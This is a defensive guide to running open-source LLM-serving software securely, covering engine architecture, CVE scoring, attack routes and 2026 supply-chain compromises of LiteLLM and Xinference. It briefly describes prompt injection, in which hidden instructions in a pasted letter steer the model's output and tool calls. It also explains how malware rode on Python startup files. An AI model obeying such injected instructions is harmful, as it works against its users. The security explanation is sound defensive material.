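# Running open-source model-serving software securely

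## What model-serving software does and where it can be attacked

Model-serving software loads the weights of a trained AI model (the numbers that training produced) and uses them to answer requests over a network. Most people who use a language model never deal with this software, because a company such as OpenAI or Google runs it and sells access. An organisation that wants to keep its documents in-house has to run the software itself. It needs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run), a machine with graphics processors (GPUs), and software to serve the model from that machine, which usually comes from an open-source project.

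*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on model services, notes that private deployments are common in finance, healthcare and government. They are attractive because they remove the operator of a hosted service, who can read every prompt and answer. The organisation must then choose the model file, run the engine, decide who may connect and keep it all patched, and the people doing this work may never have run a GPU server before.

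### Engines, model managers and gateways

An inference engine is the part of model-serving software that runs the model's computation. vLLM and SGLang are engines for servers with many users. vLLM began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, and university researchers released SGLang in 2024. llama.cpp, which the programmer Georgi Gerganov started in 2023, runs on almost any hardware, including a laptop without a GPU.

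A model manager is a layer above an engine. It downloads models by name, starts them and passes requests to the engine. Ollama is the usual example. It uses llama.cpp for the computation, so administrators who install Ollama should also follow security news about llama.cpp.

A gateway, such as the widely used LiteLLM, sits in front of one or more model servers. It checks each caller's key, enforces limits, picks a server and keeps the log, but does not run a model itself. Engines and managers come with their own web servers, so anyone who can reach an engine's port directly bypasses the gateway's checks.

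In a hypothetical example, a public agency with 300 staff runs one open-weight model with vLLM on two servers. Each server has four GPUs and its own full copy of the model. A gateway holds the users' keys and spreads requests over both servers. Caseworkers use the model to summarise letters and draft replies, so personal data passes through it all day. Two administrators look after the setup alongside their other systems.

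### One request, step by step

Suppose a caseworker at this agency pastes a citizen's letter into the chat page and asks for a summary. The chat page sends the gateway an HTTP request, the ordinary kind of web message, containing the name of the model, the conversation so far and settings such as the maximum answer length. The gateway checks the key, counts the request against the caseworker's limit, logs it and forwards it to one of the two servers.

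There it reaches a process called the API server. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds of process: an API server, which handles web requests and prepares the input; an engine core, which schedules the computation; and one worker for each GPU. A server with four GPUs therefore runs six processes, and the agency runs twelve in all. The API server and the engine core exchange messages through network-style sockets.

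The chat template, which ships with the model, turns a conversation's list of messages into the single sequence of text that the model processes, adding markers to show who is speaking. The API server then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. If the request contains a link to an image, the API server also fetches and decodes the image.

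Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes the next steps, based on the code as of August 2025. The engine core puts the request in a waiting queue and then repeats a loop. In each round, it selects requests, starting with those already in progress, runs the model once over all of them, and adds the resulting tokens to their answers. For a new request, the model first processes the whole prompt, in chunks if it is long, and then produces the answer roughly one token per round.

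For each new token, the model needs intermediate results from all the tokens before it: two sets of numbers per layer, known as keys and values. Computing them afresh every time would be absurdly slow, so the engine keeps them in GPU memory. This store is the KV cache. vLLM divides it into blocks of 16 tokens, and Gordic gives the size of a block in one layer of a standard model as

2 × 16 × (number of key-value heads) × (size of each head) × (bytes per number).

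In a model with 80 layers, 8 heads of size 128, and two bytes per number, one block takes 64 KiB per layer, or 5 MiB in total. A conversation of 10,000 tokens fills 625 blocks, or about 3 GiB. A few dozen long conversations can use up the memory that the weights leave free. When blocks run out, the engine makes new requests wait, or removes a running request's entries from the cache and recomputes them later.

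The engine handles many requests in the same round because reading the weights from memory is the slow part, and one reading can serve them all. New requests join between rounds and finished ones leave, which engineers call continuous batching. Within a round, vLLM joins all the sequences end to end into one. Position numbers and masks keep each request's computation to its own tokens, and a table for each request lists its cache blocks. *BlockJack* (2026), a paper on attacks that redirect this lookup from one user to another, reports that the engine relies on the block number in the table for both reading and writing. So the citizen's letter and a colleague's question about a disciplinary case can be next to each other in the same GPU memory, and only the engine's bookkeeping keeps them apart. The operating system normally separates one user's data from another's, but it cannot distinguish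 between them here.

The loop ends when the model produces an end marker, reaches the length limit or generates a stop phrase set by the caller. The engine then turns the tokens back into text. Many models can output a request for a tool, such as a database search, in their own format, so a parser often processes the text to recognise these requests and convert them into structured data. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, which documents a build that Red Hat supports commercially, lists automatic tool choice as off by default. An administrator who switches it on also names the parser. Finally, the API server adds details such as the token count to the answer and sends it back through the gateway to the caseworker.

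### What "community-maintained" means

The code for all the engines above is public, and anyone may propose a change. Volunteers work on it alongside employees of companies that have a stake in it. "Upstream" means the original project, as distinct from the copies and packaged builds that others supply.

vLLM is a fairly typical large project. In 2024 vLLM listed UC Berkeley, Anyscale, AWS, Databricks, IBM and several other groups as its active maintainers. Under vLLM's *Governance Process*, the right to merge code belongs to individuals and never to a company, and a change normally needs the approval of one such person, a committer. Lead maintainers may merge trivial changes and urgent fixes directly. The same document gives performance as the top priority. Its five design values do not include security, although one of them is readiness for production. vLLM's *Committers* named about 60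 active committers in late November 2026, some with "redhat" or "amd" in their account names. One of them had security as an area, and nobody owned the integration with Ray, a system for spreading work over several machines. Other committers fix security flaws too, so this is a poor measure of effort, but it does show how few people have security as their named responsibility.

The user has no contract with any of them. vLLM's licence lets anyone use the code free of charge and disclaims all warranties. The PyTorch Foundation, which has hosted vLLM since 2025, promises long-term maintenance and transparent governance for the project as a whole. The agency's two administrators still have no support contact to call and no guaranteed deadline for a fix.

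vLLM also relies on outside packages for its web server, numerical work, image decoding and much else, and those packages rely on others. The total can run into the hundreds. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025), which examined the dependencies of 52 language models, describes how a flaw in any component can spread to every project that depends on it, directly or indirectly. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier research on 1,396 vulnerability reports in 698 Python packages, which found that flaws often took more than three years to surface and that over half had no fix when they became public.

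### How flaws get numbers and scores

A reported flaw usually receives a CVE, a public identifier made of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2025-46570. Software makers, open-source projects, research groups and others assign CVEs under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Under these rules, an insecure default setting should count as a vulnerability, but a well-documented change that an administrator makes to the defaults should not. A server with no known CVEs can therefore still be exposed to the whole internet because of how somebody configured it. Products that share the same faulty code also share one CVE, so a search for "vLLM" can miss a flaw in a library that vLLM uses.

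Many CVEs come with a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. In current versions of the scale, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that the score "is not a measure of risk". The database's staff rate only the innate features of a flaw, not how a particular organisation uses the software. When a published flaw comes with no details, they assume the worst and give it a 10. A flaw scored 9.8 in a feature the agency has never switched on may matter less to it than a flaw scored 6 in the route that every chat message takes.

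A missing score is even less informative. The number of CVEs submitted each year rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, could not keep up. In April, Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reported that NIST now adds scores and other details only for the flaws it considers most critical.

Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on someone else's machine over a network, is the outcome most often rated critical. The attacker then has all the rights of the serving program, so most other safeguards on the server no longer matter.

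### Five routes of attack

Most academic work on the security of language models has been about something other than serving software. Of 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues sorted by security goal, about 44% dealt with whether the model behaves as its makers intend, for instance by refusing forbidden requests. Only 13% dealt with whether customers get the model they paid for, whether the service stays available at a fair cost, or whether anyone can be held to account. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* covers 295 security advisories, including some for vLLM, and finds weaknesses that web developers already know, such as injection and unsafe deserialization (turning received bytes back into program objects in a way that can run code). An administrator with general security experience therefore starts with most of the right instincts. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities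 in the Wild* (2025), which collected 529 reported vulnerabilities across 77 open-source projects, adds that combining so many components gives attackers more to target.

The installed packages are the earliest point of attack. If an attacker adds malicious code to any dependency, it runs when the administrator installs or starts the software, before the server has answered any requests. A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop this attack, because the administrator downloaded the code. Attackers have compromised the LiteLLM gateway this way.

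The model file is another download that people tend to trust too easily. It contains weights, settings, a chat template and sometimes program code. Files in some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as soon as a program reads them. Other formats, such as llama.cpp's GGUF, hold only data, but the program that reads them must still handle malformed files safely. The server's own working files can also be unsafe. According to vLLM's *Security*, the engine loads its cache folders without verifying their integrity. Some of the formats in those folders can carry code, so anyone who can write to them may be able to take over the server.

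Outsiders can find open network ports by scanning. vLLM's API key protects only some of the addresses on its web server. A caller without a key can use others to run the model, pause it for everybody or, in some configurations, replace its weights. The engine also opens internal ports for communication between its parts, and the vLLM documentation describes all traffic between machines as insecure by default. Even on a single machine, one of the underlying libraries may listen on every network interface. The agency's two servers do not exchange model data, but each still needs a firewall that admits only traffic from the gateway to the web port.

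Hostile requests get past all of that because they arrive with a valid key. An image link can point to an internal address that the server can reach but the sender can't. A small compressed file can expand to gigabytes when the server decodes it. Output parsers can also be attacked. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which assembled a benchmark of 116 flaws in software built around language models, refers to a vLLM advisory on remote code execution in the tool-call parser for one model, Qwen3-Coder. Such a parser processes text that the model generates, and the model's input influences that text. In principle, then, the attacker needs no account. If a citizen sends the agency a letter with hidden instructions and the caseworker pastes it in, those instructions can influence the output. Zhou and colleagues point out that current models offer nowhere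 to enforce a boundary between instructions and data, since both are tokens in one sequence.

Shared state exposes users to one another even when nobody breaks in. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) examines vLLM 0.11.2 with default settings, under which all users share one pool of cache blocks without individual quotas and the engine admits requests strictly in order of arrival. An ordinary client that sends many long requests at once can slow everyone else down. Strict quotas, fairer queues and hard limits on length each weaken the attack. Engines also reuse cached results between requests that begin with the same text, so a faster reply can reveal that somebody else has already sent that text. This matters even on a system used only by 300 colleagues if, for example, the personnel department shares the server with people it is investigating.

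### What an attacker gains

Theft of the model's weights would do the agency little harm, since anyone can download the same model. It would matter more if the agency had trained the model further on its own case files, because the weights might then contain traces of them. An attacker who altered the weights unnoticed would do more harm than one who stole them, because staff would go on trusting the model's summaries.

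Prompts and answers matter far more. They pass through the server's memory as plain text, even if they are encrypted in transit, so an attacker who controls the serving program can read them as they are processed. The gateway's log may also contain months of prompts and answers.

Administrators commonly pass credentials to the server, such as the token for downloading models or the key to a cloud storage account, through environment variables, which other code running under the same account can usually read. When vLLM uses Ray to run across several machines, it copies nearly all of these variables to every worker machine unless the operator excludes them by name. On a cloud machine, the server may also be able to get more credentials from the provider's internal metadata service.

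A thief can use stolen GPU time or sell it. The agency might notice only that answers have become slower.

Finally, an attacker who takes over a model server gains a position inside the organisation's network. The server can often reach document stores, databases and other internal systems that nobody can reach from outside, and the gateway holds the keys of all 300 users. An attacker who got in through a faulty image decoder may want this access and have no interest in the model.

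## Choosing an engine and who will maintain it

An administrator choosing model-serving software will probably compare some of these eight open-source programs: vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, Ollama, LMDeploy, LocalAI, TensorRT-LLM and Triton. LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, is an engine for servers with many users. LocalAI is a manager that puts one web interface in front of llama.cpp, vLLM and other engines. NVIDIA publishes both TensorRT-LLM, an engine for its own GPUs, and Triton, a general server that passes requests to whichever engine the operator installs behind it.

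The table describes the engines as of late 2026, when recent versions included vLLM 0.32.0, SGLang 0.5.23, llama.cpp 1.1.0 and Ollama 0.40.19. A "Hugging Face folder" holds a model's weights, settings and chat template in separate files, the usual layout on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Structured output means the engine forces the answer into a form the caller specifies, such as a record with fixed fields.

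| Program | Hardware | Model formats | Users and machines | Structured output | Images and video | Built-in authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google TPU, ordinary processors | Hugging Face folders, GGUF | Many users, several machines | Yes | Reads images, audio and video | API key, for some addresses only |
| SGLang | NVIDIA, AMD, Intel, Google TPU, Ascend, Moore Threads | Hugging Face folders, GGUF | Many users, several machines | Yes | Reads and generates images and video | API key |
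| llama.cpp | Almost anything, including laptops | GGUF | Small teams, mostly one machine | Yes | Reads images | API key |
| Ollama | NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, ordinary processors | GGUF, imports others | Small teams, one machine | Yes | Reads images, generates them experimentally | None on the local interface |
| LMDeploy | Mainly NVIDIA, also Ascend | Hugging Face folders | Many users, several machines | Yes | Reads images | API key |
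| LocalAI | Depends on the engine | Depends on the engine | Depends on the engine | Yes | Reads and generates images | API key |
| TensorRT-LLM | NVIDIA only | Hugging Face folders, compiled models | Many users, several machines | Yes | Reads images and video | Left to a proxy |
| Triton | NVIDIA, ordinary processors | Many, through plug-in engines | Many users, several machines | Depends on the engine | Depends on the engine | Can restrict some functions with a shared secret |

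These are each program's widest capabilities, but some combinations fail. Red Hat's *Version 3.4.1 release notes*, for a supported build of vLLM, warn that certain compressed models crash the server on the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. An operator should therefore test the model early on the GPUs it plans to use.

The agency with 300 staff has too many users for Ollama, which queues requests once a few are running, and probably for llama.cpp too. The authentication column matters less than it seems, because an API key proves that the caller knows the key but doesn't identify the caller or give different people different rights. Red Hat describes the keys in its build as basic protection and warns customers against treating them as a comprehensive security solution. Whichever engine the agency chooses, its gateway has to identify users and control what each of them can do.

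### Each capability adds code that an attacker can reach

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University mediates between people who find software flaws and the software's makers. Its *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes three flaws that had no patch when the notice came out on 18 May. Attackers could use them only if the operator had switched on SGLang's multimodal generation mode. The code for this mode, which generates images and video, comes with the standard package (SGLang, 2026). An organisation that used SGLang only for text therefore had the faulty code on its disk, but outsiders could not reach it.

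vLLM has had more trouble with media than with anything else. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* has 37 entries for 2026 up to October, a few of them duplicates, and about 16 concern images, audio or video. The worst allowed remote code execution on a default installation that served a video model. An error message revealed memory addresses, and a faulty image decoder then let the attacker exploit them with a malicious video.

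The other columns of the table list more flaws. Structured output lets callers supply a search pattern, and a badly chosen pattern could hang the engine for everyone. A bug in the code for GGUF models could leave part of a result unfilled, so that it still held old data from GPU memory, possibly another user's. In 2025, two components for passing data between machines allowed remote code execution. The agency needs neither component because it runs a full copy of the model on each server.

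The easiest defence is to leave unneeded features off. By default, vLLM doesn't connect to outside tools, load small add-on weights while running, accept plugins that add web addresses, or open its second network interface, which has no authentication. These defaults matter because the demonstration code interpreter, for example, runs code the model writes in a container that may still be able to reach the internal network.

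A feature that is off at startup may still be reachable. According to GitLab, a server that started with vLLM's ordinary video decoder would switch to a GPU decoder if a request specified one, even though the engine had reserved no GPU memory for it. In an earlier case, callers could crash the engine by sending a multimodal model a kind of input it wasn't supposed to support. After switching a feature off, the administrator should send a request that uses it and check that the server rejects the request.

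A smaller engine is the more thorough remedy where needs are modest. A lawyer who summarises documents on one workstation can use llama.cpp, which needs far fewer outside packages than vLLM. It isn't automatically safer, though, because it is written in C and C++, where a malformed model file or image can corrupt memory in ways that Python largely prevents.

Switching features off has drawbacks too. If the agency disables image input, caseworkers can't give the model a scanned letter. They need a separate text-recognition program, which must also decode images from strangers, but it can run on another machine, away from 300 people's conversations.

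### Who does the maintenance

No company owns vLLM, but companies seem to pay for much of the work. In *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, Luu (2026) thanks 60 people for help with the project's automatic tests. Fifteen work for Red Hat, seven each work for Meta, NVIDIA and Inferact, and only two are independent. Inferact, where Luu works, is a start-up that vLLM's creators launched in January 2026.

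The other projects depend on fewer organisations. The non-profit LMSYS hosts SGLang, and some of SGLang's contributors have formed a start-up, RadixArk, to sell services around it. The team behind llama.cpp joined the company Hugging Face in February 2026. Ollama belongs to a company of the same name, which raised $65 million in July. NVIDIA funds TensorRT-LLM and Triton and decides how they develop. Shanghai AI Laboratory's role in LMDeploy may matter to public bodies with rules about the origin of software. LocalAI is mainly the work of its founder, Ettore Di Giacinto, and volunteers.

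An engine with paid developers is more likely to have someone at work when a flaw is reported. But a start-up may run out of money or move its best people to a paid product. The licences allow others to continue with the existing code, but that helps the agency only if someone competent does so.

How a project has handled past vulnerability reports is better evidence than its funding. A project should have a private channel for reports, because a report in the public issue tracker also informs attackers. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* provides a private form on GitHub and names the four people who handle reports, at least two of them from Red Hat. They work out a fix with the maintainers, release it and publish an advisory. They try to release the fix soon after any information about the flaw becomes public. When they rate a flaw, they consider common default settings and uses, according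 to vLLM's *Security Policy*.

SGLang's record is weaker. CERT/CC got no response from the maintainers about the three flaws of May 2026 or about CVE-2026-5760, which let a malicious model run code on the server. In a later CERT/CC notice, Christopher Cullen reports that the maintainers have begun replacing pickle in the engine's internal messages, but the unsafe setting was still the default when he wrote. An operator who chooses SGLang should change that setting and shouldn't count on a quick answer to a security report. A written policy is no guarantee either, since llama.cpp has one and its disclosure process still failed.

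In *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, Sidhpurwala (2025) announced that vLLM would give early notice of security flaws only to distributors of open-source operating systems. Red Hat appears to qualify, but the agency does not. If the agency runs upstream vLLM, it will learn of a flaw at the same time as potential attackers.

Release frequency matters because a fix helps only once people can install a version that includes it. vLLM has aimed for a release every two weeks since November 2025. Luu counts 1,918 changes merged into vLLM in June 2026, or 64 a day. According to vLLM, version 0.26.0 had 212 contributors, 61 of them new to the project.

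Before each release, vLLM's maintainers run the full set of tests, measure speed and check the accuracy of the models' answers, but none of these checks tests specifically for security flaws. They added the speed and accuracy checks after version 0.20.0, in May 2026, needed two emergency patches within days. One popular model had stopped working on some new GPUs, and another had become much slower. Neither problem was a security flaw, but administrators who have had a bad upgrade tend to postpone the next one, which may contain an urgent security fix.

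A short release cycle usually means short support for old versions. The vLLM project releases security fixes in new versions and does not promise to patch earlier ones. The agency therefore gets several weeks of unrelated changes along with the fix.

### Reading the advisories

An advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with the affected versions and the fix. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* searched GitHub's advisory database for notices from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned terms such as "llm", "openai" or "vllm", and found 295, affecting 133 packages. It then looked up each package and classified 84 of them, with 226 advisories, as mainly for running or coordinating language models. The rest were supporting software or had little to do with language models.

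Each advisory carries one or more codes from a public catalogue of programming weaknesses. The most frequent were:

- code injection (24 advisories)
- command injection (22, plus 19 under a closely related code)
- unsafe deserialization (22)
- cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser (19)
- path traversal, where a crafted file name leads outside the permitted folder (18)

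*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* found no evidence of a new class of coding weakness specific to language models. The usual remedies therefore apply: validating input, avoiding formats that carry code, and setting limits.

The authors also drew a random sample of 100 advisories from the packages with some connection to language models. Two authors independently sorted these into the ten risk categories that OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes for applications built on language models. Supply chain was the largest category, with 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency (giving the model too much power to act) with 20 and prompt injection with 18. The supply-chain count includes ordinary programming mistakes in third-party components, so it doesn't mean that attackers planted malicious code in 44 packages.

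In ten of the 100 cases, prompt injection and excessive agency occurred together. In one, an attacker's text influenced the instructions the model wrote for a tool, and the tool executed them. The programming mistake is old, but a code reviewer who checks only what users type into web forms would miss that attackers can also exploit it through the model.

The study has limits as a guide to choosing an engine, because it combines engines with agent frameworks and other tools and counts only reported flaws. The pattern for vLLM alone is different. Around 20 of GitLab's 37 vLLM entries for 2026 describe flaws that let a caller crash the server or exhaust its resources, and only one describes a complete route to remote code execution. The study also found that 30 of the 162 advisories for Python packages, almost one in five, had no fix when the researchers collected the data, so even an administrator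 who read those notices promptly had nothing to install.

Comparing engines by their CVE counts can easily mislead. GitLab lists one vLLM entry for 2024, 18 for 2025 and 37 for 2026. The code has grown, since vLLM now supports more than 1,000 model architectures, but many more people also examine it. vLLM is installed over 5.6 million times a month, which makes its flaws worth finding for security researchers, and one of the 2026 entries came from a source-code audit. A project with no advisories may have excellent code, or it may have nobody who looks for flaws and publishes them. Unanswered reports can also keep a count low, as the two about SGLang suggest.

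The text of the advisories is more useful than their number. Several of vLLM's 2026 entries describe places that an earlier fix had missed. In one case, the code for a new model fetched images directly from links, bypassing protections that the maintainers had added after three earlier advisories. Persistent reviewers found this, which is a sign of close scrutiny, but it also suggests that vLLM does the same job in several places and that its maintainers sometimes miss some of them. When comparing two engines, the agency should look at how many serious flaws affected a default installation, how long the fixes took and whether the first fix worked.

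### Upstream, supported build or hosted API

Upstream vLLM has no licence fee, and its users can get fixes as soon as the project releases them. The agency's two administrators would have to follow the advisories, test each new version with their model and install it, up to 26 times a year. They could skip releases without a relevant security fix, but someone would have to read the notices to identify those releases.

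With a supported build, a company takes on part of this work. Red Hat fully supports each release of its vLLM build for seven months, and supports some releases for a further eleven months with narrower coverage. Upstream vLLM publishes about 15 versions in seven months. Red Hat commits to fixing qualifying flaws with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more, and may fix others in periodic updates. It expects customers to move to the current supported version to get these fixes.

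Version 3.4.1 of the build, for example, contains vLLM 0.18.0 and fixes six CVEs, all in libraries that vLLM uses. One of them, in the web framework Starlette, allowed attackers to bypass authentication. Without the build, the agency's administrators would have to track all these libraries themselves.

The older engine inside lacks the newest features and therefore their flaws, but the vendor has to port fixes to it, which takes time. *CVE-2026-27893* (2026), from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a flaw that let a malicious model run code even when the operator had forbidden it. The upstream project fixed it in version 0.18.0, and the flaw was public by 27 March. CIRCL also lists a repaired build in Red Hat's older 3.2 line. The build number appears to be a timestamp, which would date the build to 19 May, more than seven weeks later.

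Images for unusual hardware can contain even older code. Red Hat says its preview images for Google's and Amazon's AI chips had vLLM 0.13.0 when its main images had 0.18.0. NVIDIA also packages engines that it didn't originate, and its *SGLang Release Notes* (2026) cover two container releases of SGLang. NVIDIA sells support separately, so downloading one of its containers doesn't give the agency a support contract. Red Hat's support also depends on how an image is labeled, and some of its newer vLLM images have full support while others have none.

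A support contract has gaps that the agency should know about before signing. Red Hat promises security fixes "as they become available" rather than within a set number of days, and it can't fix flaws that nobody has found. For a related product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI, Red Hat's support excludes software that the customer adds and direct use of individual components, so the agency would have to maintain any vLLM plugin it wrote. The agency also remains responsible for its firewall, user permissions, the models it downloads and the data those models can access.

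With a hosted API, the provider runs the engine, and its full-time staff patch it. The agency needs no GPUs, but it still has to manage its own keys, users and logs. The provider also receives every prompt. The contract can limit how long the provider keeps prompts and who may read them, but the agency can verify little of this. The provider can also raise its prices, withdraw a model the agency has tested, or suspend the account. An agency that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the same version as long as its hardware works.

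Organisations usually self-host to keep their data confidential, but this works only if the operator does the security work. An unpatched server with an open port may expose the agency's letters to anyone who scans for it, whereas a hosted service exposes them to one company bound by a contract. An organisation that can't spare someone to read advisories and install urgent fixes within days would probably protect its data better with a carefully chosen provider, if the law allows it.

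A supported build of vLLM with media input switched off looks like the best fit for the agency, since two administrators with other duties can't test a new engine every fortnight. A larger organisation with its own GPU specialists has better reasons to run the upstream version. Public bodies may have less choice, because some must use images from an approved list. The choice can also vary by task. Staff could use a hosted API to draft public web pages and keep citizens' letters on the agency's own servers.

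## Installing the software without installing an attacker's code

A supported build of vLLM covers only the engine. The agency still needs a gateway, a chat page and administrator tools, and most of this software comes from public download sites. In 2026 attackers twice used those sites to spread malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway. An organisation can serve models without LiteLLM, but where it is used, it stores the keys to whatever is behind it, so a malicious copy can give an attacker all of them.

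### From the repository to the server

A release starts as source code in a public repository, usually on GitHub. When the maintainers decide to publish, an automated build system copies the code to a temporary machine called a runner, compiles it, tests it and packages the result. Python software usually ends up as a wheel, an archive that the installer only has to unpack. Many projects also build a container image, which holds the program, its libraries and part of an operating system. The build system uploads the wheels to PyPI, the Python Package Index, and the images to a container registry such as Docker Hub.

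The administrator runs an installer such as pip on the agency's server. The installer fetches the package from PyPI, identifies which other packages it depends on, fetches those too, and unpacks everything into a folder called site-packages.

An attacker can interfere at any point on this route. An attacker with a maintainer's account can change the source code, though other people may notice. Malicious code on the runner can alter the package or steal the runner's passwords without changing the public source. An attacker with a stolen upload token can send a package straight to PyPI, bypassing the repository and the build system. Anyone who controls the registry account can move a container tag such as `latest` to a different image. An administrator who has read all the source code on GitHub therefore still doesn't know what pip will install. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*,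 published by Mozilla.ai, treats this mismatch between source and package as the main lesson of the first LiteLLM attack.

Attackers can also leave the real project alone and upload a package with a similar name. OSV's *Malicious code in vllm-plugins (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious packages, describes a package unrelated to the vLLM project that copied environment variables during installation. The analyst suspected that it came from security testers but classed it as malicious because of the data it took.

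There seem to be no public reports of a poisoned official release of vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama as of early December 2026. The closest case is Xinference, an open-source framework for running models on one machine or several. On 22 April 2026, three malicious versions, 2.6.0 to 2.6.2, appeared on PyPI. According to OSV's *Malicious code in xinference (PyPI)* (2026), someone first submitted a malicious pull request (a proposed code change) that made the project's build system leak its secrets. OX Security found that the project's bot account then added the malware to the source code.

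The code ran whenever a program imported Xinference, including when the server started. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and environment variables and sent them out. *TeamPCP strikes again* (Satou, 2026) attributed the attack to the criminal group TeamPCP, whose name was in the code. The group denied it and blamed a copycat. *TeamPCP Injects Two-Stage Credential Stealer into xinference PyPI Package* (Likhith, 2026) found some support for the denial, because TeamPCP's earlier malware encrypted what it stole and this malware didn't. Nobody has published the number of victims.

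Engines reach their users through the same index and registries, so their clean record so far is weak evidence that they are safe.

### March 2026: a poisoned security scanner

Trivy is an open-source program that searches software for known flaws, and many projects run it automatically in every build. On 19 March 2026, TeamPCP took over a Trivy project service account and published a malicious version, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the attackers also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's ready-made build step for GitHub. A project that requested an older version by its tag could therefore get the malicious one.

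LiteLLM used the Trivy scanner in its builds. Techzine explains that the infected scanner could read the runner's memory, where it found the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March the attackers used this token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, so the malicious code never appeared in LiteLLM's repository.

The malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported the affected part of the package. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that made the malware run far more often. In both versions, it searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and settings for Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines. It also installed a background service and, where it found Kubernetes, tried to start containers with full rights over their host. According to Trend Micro, the campaign did not specifically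 target AI.

Published figures for this attack conflict. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports over 40,000 downloads, and CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* gives an exposure of about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives more than 119,000 downloads and 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are preferable because PyPI runs the index and quarantined the files itself. HiddenLayer, a security company, counted 102,293 downloads of version 1.82.8 and 16,846 of version 1.82.7 in PyPI's public data, a total of 119,139.

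The 40-minute figure doesn't fit that total either. People and machines normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only about 68,000 installs across all versions.

PyPI used the same rate to estimate how many users had let the installer choose the version. PyPI would normally see about 258,000 installs in 152 minutes, and installs of the malicious versions equaled about 46% of that number. PyPI concluded that between 40 and 50% of all installs fetched the newest version. The number of infected machines is unknown and probably much lower than the number of downloads, since mirrors and build systems download packages repeatedly.

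The first report reached PyPI after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. Thirteen users had reported it by then. This was faster than most security work, but too slow to protect anyone whose build ran that morning.

The security company Hudson Rock later found a 153 GB archive of stolen material. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the archive held 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains, and that 118,829 of the files were dumps from build runners. Headlines about 434,000 compromised build pipelines seem to be based on the file count, so the number of pipelines is probably much smaller. The dumps show that attackers took a great deal of material from build machines, which many organisations guard less carefully than their production servers.

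### How Python startup files run malware

Unpacking a wheel doesn't run the code in it. That code usually runs only when a program imports the package, but Python can also run code from a malicious package that no program has imported.

Every time Python starts, it looks in site-packages for `.pth` files. These normally list extra folders where Python should look for packages, but Python executes any line that begins with "import". Python also runs `sitecustomize.py` if it finds one. Both features have legitimate uses, such as adapting Python to an organisation's needs.

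The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 used both a `.pth` file and a `sitecustomize.py` file. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three extra files in the release. The `.pth` file was 12 bytes long, and its single line loaded a credential stealer from the file beside it. `sitecustomize.py` contained a backdoor that, once an hour, looked up a server address in a file on GitHub, ran the stealer again, and then downloaded and executed whatever code that server supplied.

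Any Python program in the same environment would start this malware. If the agency had installed LiteLLM alongside vLLM on one of its GPU servers, the next start of vLLM would have launched the malware with vLLM's permissions, even if nobody had ever started LiteLLM. pip is also a Python program, so an administrator who used it to remove LiteLLM would have launched the malware again.

Giving each program its own container or Python environment limits which programs can trigger such files, but it does less to limit what the malware can read afterwards. PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the incident, lists what the stealer collected, including the environment variables of every process it could read, cloud credentials from the provider's metadata service, and Hugging Face tokens. If the stealer found the address of LiteLLM's database, it also copied the tables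 that hold the keys for all the model providers behind the gateway.

### October 2026: malware from the official pipeline

After the March incident, LiteLLM's developers moved their release process to a separate repository, stopped using a permanent PyPI token and began signing their container images. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced version 1.83.0 on 30 March as the first clean release from the new pipeline, but the same pipeline published malware less than seven months later.

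Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file in one of the company's public repositories exposed the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose code changes. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but failed to revoke the master key.

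On 10 October an attacker used this key to enter the platform. The platform needed access to GitHub to submit its proposals, and the company had given it a token with full rights from the account that owned its entire GitHub organisation. GitHub issues such tokens after the user has logged in with a second factor and doesn't ask for that factor again when the token is used, even for sensitive changes. The attacker copied the token and gained owner-level access to every repository.

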